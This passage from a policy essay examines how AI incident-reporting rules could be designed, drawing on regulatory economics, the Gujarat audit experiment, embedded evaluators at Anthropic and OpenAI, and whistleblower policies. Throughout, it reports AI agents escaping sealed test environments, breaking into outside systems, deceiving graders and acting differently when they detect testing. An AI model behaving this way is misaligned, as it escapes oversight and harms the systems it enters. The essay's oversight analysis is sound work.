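Leniency can encourage violations if it is too generous. In the example with a $10 million fine, a violation that earns a firm $1 million isn't worth committing when confessing costs $1.9 million. Under a full amnesty, the firm could commit the violation, confess and keep the $1 million. The EPA guards against this by taking back the economic benefit, but that also discourages firms from confessing to their most profitable violations. An AI regulator that wanted to take back a $20 million gain from delay would need a much higher maximum fine than California's.

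The EPA and the FAA withhold leniency from repeat offenders. Toffel and Short's results give this policy some support, though the difference they found between facilities with recent violations and those with clean records was only marginally significant. *Virtue or Else*, in Stanford Social Innovation Review, describes further research by Short, who found that firms keep promises to police themselves under certain conditions and that regulators get better results by monitoring firms than by warning them.

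But refusing any discount gives a repeat offender a strong reason to hide its next violation. It would pay $10 million if it confessed, but expects to pay only $2 million if it stays silent. Kaplow and Shavell's reasoning suggests raising both fines instead. If the fine were $20 million for a hidden repeat violation and just under $4 million for a confessed one, a firm that confessed would pay twice as much as a first offender, but still less than the $4 million it would expect to pay if it stayed silent.

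For AI developers, regulators would also have to decide what counts as a repeat offence. Anthropic found most of its models' break-ins in one search. If each counted as a separate offence, a developer would lose its leniency by searching thoroughly. A fairer rule would count only incidents that happen after a developer has learned of the cause and had time to fix it. OpenAI's case would then be harder to excuse, because its agents reached the internet again after the company had repaired the compromised installation.

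## Outside checks on what firms report

A fine for hiding a problem deters a firm only if someone might discover the problem. Discovery is more likely when officials have a source of information that the firm doesn't control, such as an auditor, an outside researcher or a worried employee. Such a source can also change what a firm does when there is no fine.

### Why a second source matters before any penalty

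Suppose a firm earns $20 million as long as customers believe its product is safe. The product has a fault that would cost $10 million to fix. If nobody else can discover the fault, the firm keeps $20 million by hiding it and $10 million by fixing it, so it hides the fault.

If an outside tester has a 60% chance of revealing the fault before customers buy, hiding it is worth only $8 million on average, so the firm does better to fix it. Fixing becomes the better choice once the chance of exposure passes 50%, even without a threat of punishment.

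A second source also makes it harder for a firm to pass for one of Dye's uninformed firms.

An outside check only works if the checker is willing to contradict the firm. A checker that the firm hires, pays and can replace has a strong reason not to.

### The Gujarat audit experiment

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tests what happens when the firm loses that control. Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required factories with high pollution potential to hire an auditor, who visits three times a year, measures their pollution and reports to the state regulator.

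Plants could buy an audit for as little as $200 to $300, less than it cost to collect and analyse the samples, so some auditors were probably not taking all the readings they reported. The rules still looked strict, because the regulator could strip a dishonest auditor of its certificate and an audit firm could serve the same plant for at most three years in a row.

The researchers worked with the regulator on a new system and tried it on 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They chose about half the plants at random to use the new system in 2009 and 2010, while the rest went on hiring their own auditors. The new system had four parts:

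- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees (about $900). Plants under the old system reported paying 24,000 on average.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings at the same spots, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the repeat readings. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

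Towards the end, the colleges also made surprise visits to a sample of plants under the old system, so the researchers could compare the two groups of auditors against the same independent measurements.

Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where they were presumably less likely to attract the regulator's attention than readings far below it. For particulate matter, auditors reported that 7% of plants were over the limit when the true figure was 59%, according to Duflo and colleagues.

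Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report compliance. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firm reported more truthfully at the plants where it had been assigned at random. The improvement therefore came from the auditors' incentives rather than from selecting more honest auditors.

Average pollution at the plants also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations. Most of the drop came from the dirtiest plants, which had the most to fear because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for readings far above the limit. Like the firm in the example above, these plants had less to gain from hiding a problem and more reason to fix it.

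Duflo and colleagues introduced all four parts together, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. They argue that the parts depend on one another. Doing the work properly would have cost an auditor about 26,000 rupees more per audit, but the new fee was only 21,000 rupees higher on average, so better pay alone would not have made honest work worthwhile. Surprise checks alone would have left auditors with a reason to be lenient, because plants would still have decided whom to rehire.

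Independent auditors made the reports more accurate, but the new system did not get more plants to file. Between 26% and 36% of plants submitted no audit in a given year, and the difference between the two groups was not statistically significant.

### Checks that firms can see coming

Plants under both systems knew the date of each audit in advance, so they could run their filters that day and switch them off afterwards. The surprise visits made switching them off riskier.

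Eric Zou's *Unwatched Pollution* (2021) shows what can happen when every check is predictable. Under the US Clean Air Act, many air quality monitors ran only once every six days, on a public schedule. Using satellite data, Zou found that the air near these monitors was significantly dirtier on days when they were off. Cities also issued more air quality warnings on monitored days, which suggests that local governments helped bring the readings down.

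Suppose a plant can run a filter for $1,000 a day and pays a $10,000 fine for a dirty reading. If inspectors come every sixth day, the plant can run the filter only on those days, about 61 a year, and never pay a fine. If they make the same number of visits on random days, the expected fine for each day without the filter is about $1,667, so running it all year costs the plant less.

For AI developers, the predictable check is the test of a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught incidents like the Hugging Face break-in, which arose much earlier in development. Tests can also be predictable to the model, and some models behave differently when they detect signs of testing.

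An outsider who can search old logs largely avoids the timing problem, because the developer created those logs without knowing which ones someone would later read.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Both companies have recently given outside evaluators access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had begun to receive "employee-like access". Six METR staff have this access. The company said it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. It therefore wants evaluators to study the evidence and publish their conclusions. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require some redactions.

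A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors, each with a different task:

- Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models for deceptive behaviour, will have six people at OpenAI for four months. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says they will study whether models try to subvert their own alignment or the company's controls.
- METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.
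- Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own alignment tests.
- Goodfire will analyse the internal workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, compares this to contract work.

In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised employee-like access. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says its access is not comparable. Transluce's staff can use a handful of models, selected tests and many transcripts from earlier runs. They can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether they get it. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, which makes it harder for OpenAI to refuse because readers will wonder why it did.

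Critics want assessors to have more contact with staff. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complained that only two of the assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to OpenAI employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of evaluation and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors. It also said assessors can ask to speak to employees it hasn't approved in advance.

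The table compares the arrangements with the Gujarat reform.

| Feature of the Gujarat reform | METR at Anthropic | Assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Someone other than the firm picks the checker | No. Anthropic picked METR | No. OpenAI picked all four and must approve Transluce's staff |
| The firm doesn't pay the checker | Mostly. METR took no payment for its November assessment but used free tokens | Partly. Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI covers its computing costs |
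| The checker takes its own measurements | Partly. METR analyses Anthropic's internal data and interviews staff | Partly. Transluce and Apollo can run their own tests on selected models |
| The regulator gets the full report | No. METR publishes a report that Anthropic can redact | No. OpenAI can request redactions. Transluce's full report goes to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board |
| A second checker makes surprise visits | None announced | None announced |

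Both arrangements do best on how the checker is paid and worst on who chooses it. Payment was only part of the problem in Gujarat, where auditors also wanted plants to hire them again. An evaluator that takes no money still needs the developer's permission to continue its work, and research organisations value access to frontier laboratories.

### What evaluators may publish

Publication terms have become more favourable to METR. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined Anthropic's August report under older terms that let the company veto the whole review. Anthropic made no redactions, but an evaluator who knows the company has a veto may write more cautiously from the start.

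The new terms have had one large test. METR staff worked at Anthropic for over eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, though they would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

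The public can check only part of the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to a notice at the top, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove information that could speed up other developers. That is a reasonable aim, but redactions could also protect a company from embarrassment, and readers can't tell which purpose they serve. METR was allowed to disclose that redactions had been made, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know how much they are taking on trust.

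OpenAI's terms differ between outside evaluators. It may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but it may not request removals simply because a finding is unfavourable. Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. This is a serious limit because an unreleased research model carried out most of the Hugging Face attack.

### Whether the evaluators are independent enough

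*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is not, because it has too few staff, is too close to the company and has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges points out that an accountant with comparable ties to a client might have to withdraw from an audit.

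METR's published work is better than one would expect from this criticism. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the company's February 2026 report did not adequately support its claim that the risk was very low. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covered the August report, agreed that catastrophic risk from the models was low but called it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

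METR also saw a confidential version of the August report and could compare it with the public one. According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, the public version said that AI was making Anthropic's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2", while the confidential version gave a central estimate just below 2 and added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. From figures in the confidential version, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

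Anthropic's public statement was accurate, and the company believed its estimate was more likely too high than too low. But a reader of the public version could not have known how close the estimate was to 2. Without an inside reader, the difference in emphasis would probably have stayed hidden.

These cases show that METR is willing to disagree with Anthropic, but not what it would do if a finding put its access at risk.

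Even a fully independent evaluator would have a harder job than the auditors in Gujarat, because two engineers who measure the same chimney should get similar readings. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that no settled methods exist for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and that companies rarely make claims precise enough to verify or refute. METR found that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Two honest teams could therefore reach different conclusions. Repeat checks would work better on narrower facts, such as how many times a developer ran a test or whether a model reached the internet.

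### Finding incidents from outside

Some researchers can investigate agents without the developer's permission, because agents leave traces on public websites. Transluce's *Incident Investigations* lists five public investigations from September and October 2026. The first found early agent activity, including attempted hacking, in the records of urlquery.net, a public service for scanning web pages. Another reported that agents appeared to use aggressive techniques to get public data from American and Canadian government websites. Lemieux and Abouzeid cite an independent laboratory's finding that agents were probing public data providers for weaknesses as early as March, well before the summer's announcements.

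These investigations are more independent than embedded assessments because the developer doesn't choose the investigator, set the scope or approve the text. It also can't know in advance which public records someone will search.

Attributing incidents is harder. Two of the five investigations list both the model and its operator as unknown. A third lists models from MiniMax, GLM and Grok, but investigators who know the model can't always tell who was running it, especially if anyone can download the weights. No company has to answer for an incident if nobody can identify the operator.

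Suppose half of all incidents leave a public trace, researchers notice a third of those, and they can identify the operator in half of the cases they notice. They would then link one incident in twelve to a company. If they could always identify the operator, that share would double to one in six without any more searching.

Outsiders also can't see what happens only within a developer's systems, such as a model deceiving an automated grader during training. They can find an incident like the German wiki episode, but not the internal discussion of what to do about it. Public traces are a poor guide to how common misbehaviour is because they overrepresent agents that use open websites.

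An organisation that works both inside and outside a developer may have to accept restrictions on what it publishes. Under its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, Transluce generally warns a developer about a security vulnerability first and publishes within 60 days if the system is publicly available. It decides case by case whether to give advance notice of behavioural flaws such as deception. But the policy makes an exception for binding agreements, including those that give Transluce privileged access. A flaw that Transluce could publish freely if discovered from outside might therefore stay confidential if discovered while working inside OpenAI. Transluce says embedded assessments can't replace other forms of public oversight, and it plans to continue its public investigations.

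### What employees can report

Employees know things that evaluators and public records may not reveal, such as whether managers ignored a warning. California's SB 53 gives whistleblower protections to employees who manage the risk of critical safety incidents, but Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed who qualifies and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted.

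The law's narrow coverage matters because the first person to notice a problem may have a job it doesn't cover. At OpenAI, an internal team saw the agents' messages in May, and on-call staff dealt with the security alert in June. It is unclear whether SB 53 would have protected any of them if they had gone to the state. Outside evaluators are not the developer's employees, so the law probably doesn't protect them.

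OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) covers more people, including interns, contractors and anyone else who provides services to the company. It forbids retaliation against those who raise concerns in good faith. They can use an anonymous reporting line or go to an outside authority without telling OpenAI first, and the policy lists the California Attorney General's hotline. But it is a company policy, so contractors can't rely on it the way employees can rely on a statute.

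OpenAI's policy has different processes for misconduct and other safety concerns. For misconduct such as fraud or an intentional breach of safety policy, OpenAI aims to acknowledge the report within two business days, assign an investigator and give an update within 30 days. For other safety concerns, the compliance team checks whether the right people are making the decision with enough information, and may refer the concern to senior leaders or a board committee. OpenAI says in the policy that this review is not a formal investigation.

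The difference has a sensible basis, since many safety concerns are disagreements about judgement rather than accusations of wrongdoing. But the policy's examples of safety concerns include failure to comply with the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's own safety rules. An employee who reports an apparently unintentional breach may therefore get a review of who made the decision, but no formal finding on whether the company broke its rules.

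Employees who speak to the press have much less protection. According to the policy, unauthorised leaks to the media are misconduct, and EU law protects public disclosure only in limited circumstances, such as when an authority has failed to act. The unnamed employees who spoke to Reuters about the wiki incident therefore took a risk they would have avoided by calling the Attorney General, though a confidential call might not have informed the public.

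Embedded evaluators could give employees another way to be heard, but OpenAI limits this too. If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to NPR. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo may disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm something. This protects OpenAI against rumours and misunderstandings, but an employee who wants to stay anonymous would do better to tell the evaluators which logs to read.

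## Building a reporting rule and testing it against each tactic

Outside checks can show officials that a report is missing or misleading. Legislators still have to decide which events firms must report, what each report must contain and who will read it, and a choice that makes one tactic harder often makes another easier.

Wei and Heim looked for lessons in nine American industries, including nuclear power, rail and healthcare. Their work is most relevant to the dispute over near misses, events that could have caused harm but didn't. Arnold and Llerena want AI laws to collect information before anyone is hurt. The Frontier Model Forum, whose members would have to file the reports, wants narrow definitions and would leave near misses to voluntary sharing. Wei and Heim note that near-miss systems are usually voluntary but say they could be compulsory if reporting brings no punishment. Singer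 and colleagues describe how to triage incident information as one of the early choices that will shape California's system for years.

### Triggers that don't require harm or intent

Most reporting triggers in the state laws require harm or a judgement that a model used deception. An engineer can more easily establish whether a model entered another organisation's computers, altered a log, or used a password nobody had given it, so triggers like these leave less to interpret.

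Vague reporting duties encourage evasion, as carmakers have shown. When American rules didn't make clear which documents about defects they had to hand over, manufacturers denied that defects existed, gave regulators confusing answers, or said the faults had nothing to do with safety, according to Wei and Heim. One manufacturer later issued a voluntary recall for the faults the regulator had identified.

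Precise wording can leave gaps too. Some state laws on data breaches exempted encrypted data, and companies then didn't report breaches in which the thief had also taken the encryption key. In states that closed this loophole, consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1%.

The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the US House in July 2026, went further than the state laws. The Canary Institute's *Congress moves at tech pace* (2026) identifies three reporting triggers in that version that don't require harm: unauthorised access to a model's weights, a model deceiving its developer to subvert controls, and loss of control. The institute reads "loss of control" as covering any escape from a test environment, but wants the bill to say so explicitly.

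The drawback of a rule that covers all incidents is the number of reports it would collect. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, fewer than 1% of reported safety incidents caused major harm and 82% caused none. If AI incidents followed the same pattern, such a rule would collect more than 100 times as many reports as one limited to major harm.

### Severity levels, and totals that mean something

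Legislators can limit the volume of reports by requiring individual reports only for serious events and periodic totals for the rest. But severity is hard to define for AI. *When should an AI incident trigger an international response*, a post on LessWrong, finds that existing severity scales lack adequate categories for manipulation and psychological harm, and that loss of control is also poorly defined. Until the scales and definitions improve, severity levels based on what the model did are safer than levels based on how dangerous it seemed. Any boundary between levels still gives a firm a reason to classify an event just below it.

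The same post lists clustering rules, which determine when several events count as one, among the definitions that a reporting system needs. If one faulty setting lets 300 test runs reach the internet, filing 300 reports would waste time. A single report is better, as long as it gives the number of runs and describes the worst of them.

A total also needs a denominator. Suppose developer A reports 40 escapes in 2 million monitored agent hours (an hour of work by one AI agent), and developer B reports 10 in 100,000. B has a quarter as many escapes but five times the rate.

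OpenAI has published figures of this kind. IT Brief UK reports that the company monitored tens of millions of tasks by its internal coding agents over five months and found none at the highest severity level. OpenAI counted about 1,000 moderate alerts, at most one for every 20,000 tasks. But these figures cover coding agents, so they are weak evidence of how agents behave in a hacking test like the one that led to the Hugging Face break-in.

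A developer could also improve its rate by running millions of hours of easy work, so totals should separate training, testing and ordinary use. They should also show how many hours nobody monitored. Otherwise a developer that watches its agents closely will look worse than one that hardly watches them.

### A short notice, then a full account

Wei and Heim, like Arnold and Llerena, suggest letting developers send a brief first report and add details later. The Frontier Model Forum warns that reports will be unreliable if deadlines are set as though the company has already found the cause.

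A recent case shows why a firm should send its first notice before it finishes investigating. Fischer and Presta report that after OpenAI discovered that one of its agents had breached the Australian Medicare statistics portal, it took a month to tell the government, and then did so by emailing a general public inbox. OpenAI apologised and said it should have shared preliminary findings sooner instead of finishing its internal investigation first. A duty to send a short notice to a named office would have addressed both the delay and the misdirected email.

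Early notices will sometimes be wrong, and officials may spend time on false alarms. A developer could also file a vague notice to meet the deadline and then add little. Europe's code of practice addresses this by requiring updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days after the incident ends, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025). Since the developer has some say over when an incident ends, setting a fixed date for the final report would make it harder to delay.

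### Fixed questions and the firm's own ranking

The European code also requires a timeline, the harm, the people affected, the chain of events, the model's role, the corrective action and the root cause. The American forms ask for far less. Arnold and Llerena list questions, some of them from the researcher Stephen Casper, that would work well as fixed fields:

- How hard was it to escape the test environment?
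- What instructions and incentives did the developer give the model?
- How did the model and its safeguards differ from the public version?
- How did the developer detect the incident, and how long did that take?
- Had anything similar happened before?

A direct question makes an omission visible. OpenAI could leave the prompt out of its public report on the Hugging Face break-in without comment, but to omit it from a form that asked for it, the company would have had to leave a field blank or explain why. Developers need to be able to answer "not yet known" in a first notice, and should then give the answer in the full account. Forms also tend to be designed around the last incident, so they need an open question for anything their designers didn't foresee.

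The developer could also rank its reports from most to least serious. Because it knows more about them than officials do, its ranking could help officials decide how to spend their limited time, but the developer could also hide a damaging report near the bottom. Random checks reduce that risk. Suppose an agency receives 200 reports, reads the top 20 and picks another 20 at random from the remaining 180. It would have an 11% chance of reading any one buried report, and a 45% chance of reading at least one if the developer had buried five. To deter a developer that would gain $2 million by burying one report, the penalty would need to be more than $18 million.

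### Confidential and public versions

Officials need details that would help attackers or competitors if published, so a serious incident should have a confidential report and a shorter public one. Kolt and colleagues also proposed matching the information to the recipient. The public report is useful because outsiders can notice things that officials miss. Arnold and Llerena note that many of the best questions about the Hugging Face break-in came from academics, online sceptics, and employees of OpenAI and its competitors.

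The two versions can differ in emphasis even when both are accurate, as Anthropic's did on how much AI was speeding up its research. Someone who has read both should therefore be able to require a correction. The developer could also publish a cryptographic hash of the confidential version, as Anthropic did with its details of unpatched vulnerabilities.

Confidentiality should not prevent officials from sharing reports with one another. Arnold and Llerena criticise state laws that restrict sharing assessments of internal AI use, because the federal government is better placed to act on national security threats. They also point out that the EU AI Act lets the Commission share information with other countries under confidentiality agreements.

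### An agency that can ask questions

Suppose five developers each send 40 serious reports a year, and an official needs three working days to read one, question the developer and reply. That is 600 days of work a year, or roughly three full-time staff. This is a small team, but its members would need enough technical skill to recognize an evasive answer, and investigating the worst incidents would take many more people.

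They would also need legal powers. The Canary Institute objects that the FRONTIER Act, as introduced, provided no money and no power to issue subpoenas or demand documents. It contrasts the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air crashes and has subpoena power and a permanent basis in law, with the Cyber Safety Review Board, which was created in 2022 on the same model but had neither. The review board produced a thorough report on an attack on Microsoft Exchange, but a departmental memo dissolved it in January 2025, during another investigation.

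Feedback also matters, because a developer that hears which details were useful can write a better report next time and leave out material nobody needs. Wei and Heim report that only 23 of 800 American railroad companies joined a confidential reporting scheme modelled on aviation's, and that some withdrew because they thought it was ineffective. The Frontier Model Forum agrees that governments should build the capacity to respond alongside the duty to report.

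Wei and Heim also warn that a regulator may avoid asking for reports that would make it look bad, which is one argument for sending some reports to a separate body. They see another problem in having too many recipients. In cybersecurity, 22 US federal agencies have at least 45 reporting requirements, some of them duplicates. The US Coast Guard runs a single contact point that forwards reports of spills, rail accidents and other incidents to the right agency, and a similar one could serve AI developers.

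### An illustrative rule

The author devised the following rule and set its deadlines by judgement, not from research findings. The rule applies to frontier developers and to the outside companies that test their models. It covers all of a frontier developer's general-purpose models, released or not, regardless of how much computing power was used to train them.

| Type of event | What it includes | First notice | Full account |
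|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent | Death or serious injury; imminent danger; stolen weights; a model that the developer can't stop | 24 hours | 30 days after the notice |
| Serious | A model enters someone else's system without permission, reaches the internet from a sealed test environment, alters logs, or uses credentials nobody gave it | 72 hours | 30 days after the notice |
| Minor | Failed attempts at any of the above | None | Quarterly totals |
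| Near-threshold test result | A dangerous capability score whose margin of error reaches the threshold in the developer's safety framework | 14 days | With the notice, including every run |

The reporting period starts when an employee or contractor sees evidence of the event, or seven days after an automated alert, whichever comes first. This gives staff time to dismiss false alarms but stops a developer from delaying a report by leaving alerts unread.

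The other provisions are:

- Reports go to one agency, which forwards them to other authorities.
- Events with the same cause can share a report that gives their number and describes the worst.
- Every quarter, the developer ranks its serious reports and gives totals with monitored and unmonitored agent hours.
- Every quarter, it also tests its most capable internal model, using methods registered in advance.
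- A public version accompanies each full account, though the agency can postpone it while a weakness remains open to attack. Near-threshold results stay confidential until the model's release.
- The agency can demand logs, question staff and check reports at random, and it must reply to every serious report.

### A harmless escape

Suppose an agent in a sealed hacking test finds an open connection on Monday, reads a public web page and stops. An automated monitor raises an alert that day, and an engineer looks at it on Wednesday morning. The developer must notify the agency by Saturday morning. The full account and its public version follow within 30 days. If the same fault affected 300 runs, one report covers them all.

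California's law would not require a report, because nobody was hurt and the agent didn't deceive anyone. The FRONTIER Act, as the Canary Institute reads it, would require a federal report within 72 hours. The Frontier Model Forum would probably leave such an event to voluntary sharing.

The early history of the Hugging Face break-in supports a compulsory notice. An OpenAI team noticed forbidden internet access around 26 May, so a notice would have been due around 29 May and a full account in late June, about two weeks before the break-in began. Even if officials had done nothing with the account, writing it would have made someone at OpenAI ask how the agents got out.

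A developer could avoid the duty by no longer describing its test environments as sealed. The form should therefore ask what access the developer meant the agent to have, and the agency should compare the answer with the test plan.

### A testing company warns its clients

Suppose a company that tests models for four developers discovers on 1 March that its test computers had internet access, and tells all four that day. The testing company and each developer must notify the agency by 4 March, even if they don't yet know whether any model entered an outside system. Each developer then searches its records and includes the result in its full account, due by 3 April, even if it found nothing. If a search shows that a model did enter someone's system, a new 72-hour period begins for that event.

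The agency would see five notices with one cause and could warn other developers that used the same setup. It would also know which developers had received the warning, so a silent developer could no longer pass as uninformed, as firms can in Dye's model.

When this happened in 2026, Google confirmed its incidents about seven weeks after hearing from the testing company. Under this rule, officials would have known within days, but the public would have learned only about two weeks sooner.

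Under this duty, the testing company might lose clients by reporting faults that involve them. Clients might also ask for warnings by telephone instead of in writing, so the rule would need to cover spoken warnings, although those are harder to prove.

### A score just below the danger line

Suppose a developer's safety framework requires stronger safeguards once a model can complete 50% of a set of difficult hacking tasks. The model completes 46 out of 100. The 95% margin of error is about 10 points, so the true rate could be above 50%. The developer has 14 days to send the agency the result, every run, the number of attempts allowed and the computing power used. Competitors and the public don't see this report yet, because a published warning could reveal a lead and encourage rivals to hurry.

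A developer could avoid the notice by running more tasks. If it ran 1,600 and the score stayed at 46%, the margin would shrink to about 2.4 points and no notice would be due. This is a good incentive because the extra testing makes the result more reliable. Weak elicitation is a worse way to avoid the notice. If the developer gave the model poor tools and the model completed only 35 tasks, the margin wouldn't reach 50% either. The registered methods help with this only if they require a serious effort, and the agency may need a second team to repeat the test.

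Voluntary promises offer less. The Future of Life Institute found in November 2025 that Anthropic had promised to tell the US government if a model needed more than the company's second level of protection. Google DeepMind aimed to share information if a model had reached a critical capability level and posed an unmitigated and material risk to public safety. The institute found no comparable commitment from OpenAI, Meta or xAI. None of the promises it found clearly covers a model that is just short of the threshold for reporting.

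### Tactics and design features

| Tactic | Feature that curbs it | What the feature can encourage | Partial remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silence | Testing companies notify the agency too, and developers report searches that found nothing | Not testing: clients avoid outside testers or written warnings | Required tests; protection for people who report |
| Narrow classification | Triggers based on what the model did | Over-reporting: many more events qualify | Totals for minor events; shared reports |
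| Delay | A short first notice | Over-reporting: vague notices filed just in case | A full account on a fixed date |
| Over-reporting | Severity levels | Narrow classification: serious events labelled minor | Random checks of the logs behind the totals |
| Burial | Fixed questions and the firm's own ranking | Burial in a new place, near the bottom of the ranking | Random checks of low-ranked reports |
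| Not testing | Compulsory quarterly tests | Selecting results: weak tests that meet the requirement | Registered methods; a second team |
| Selecting results | Disclosure of every run | Burial: too many results to read | A summary in a fixed format |

Confidential versions can also make firms less likely to withhold information for fear of rivals, but fewer people read them, so a buried fact is less likely to be noticed. Most of the remedies in the last column need staff.

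### When firms adapt to the rule

Firms can look for ways around any fixed rule. Under this one, a developer might give its agents broad permissions in advance, so that hardly anything they did counted as unauthorised. It might also keep fewer logs. Wei and Heim cite research suggesting that firms may document less when they fear their records will be used against them in court.

When officials can see how firms are evading a reporting rule, the power to change it would let them close a gap like the one for stolen encryption keys without waiting for the legislature. Arnold and Llerena add that an agency could stop collecting reports on events that have become well understood, which would free staff to work on new ones. They recommend narrow rulemaking power for these reasons.

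Rulemaking can also be very slow. In 2022 Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents in critical infrastructure, and four years later a reportable incident still had no settled definition, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). The institute uses this comparison to criticise a proposed federal AI framework that would have a government body develop key measurements later, together with the companies it would measure. Companies know best what their logs record, and the Frontier Model Forum reasonably asks for a say in the definitions. But Wagner's work on information capture suggests that companies could dominate a long technical process.

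A statute should therefore contain definitions that work from the first day and let the agency amend them later. It could let the agency add a question or trigger immediately for up to a year, but require the full procedure to make the addition permanent. When a definition changes, developers should report totals under both the old and new versions for a while, so that readers can tell whether a change in the numbers comes from the models or the wording.

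Officials can't amend the rule to address an evasion they haven't noticed. Random checks are more useful against such evasions, because a developer can't predict which logs the agency will ask for.

The models may adapt as well. The Canary Institute points out that a developer under pressure to report fewer escapes could train its models not to attempt them, or could end up with models that attempt them only when nobody is watching. Either would reduce the number of reports. To tell which had happened, the agency would need tests that the developer hadn't used in training and that the model couldn't easily recognise as tests.
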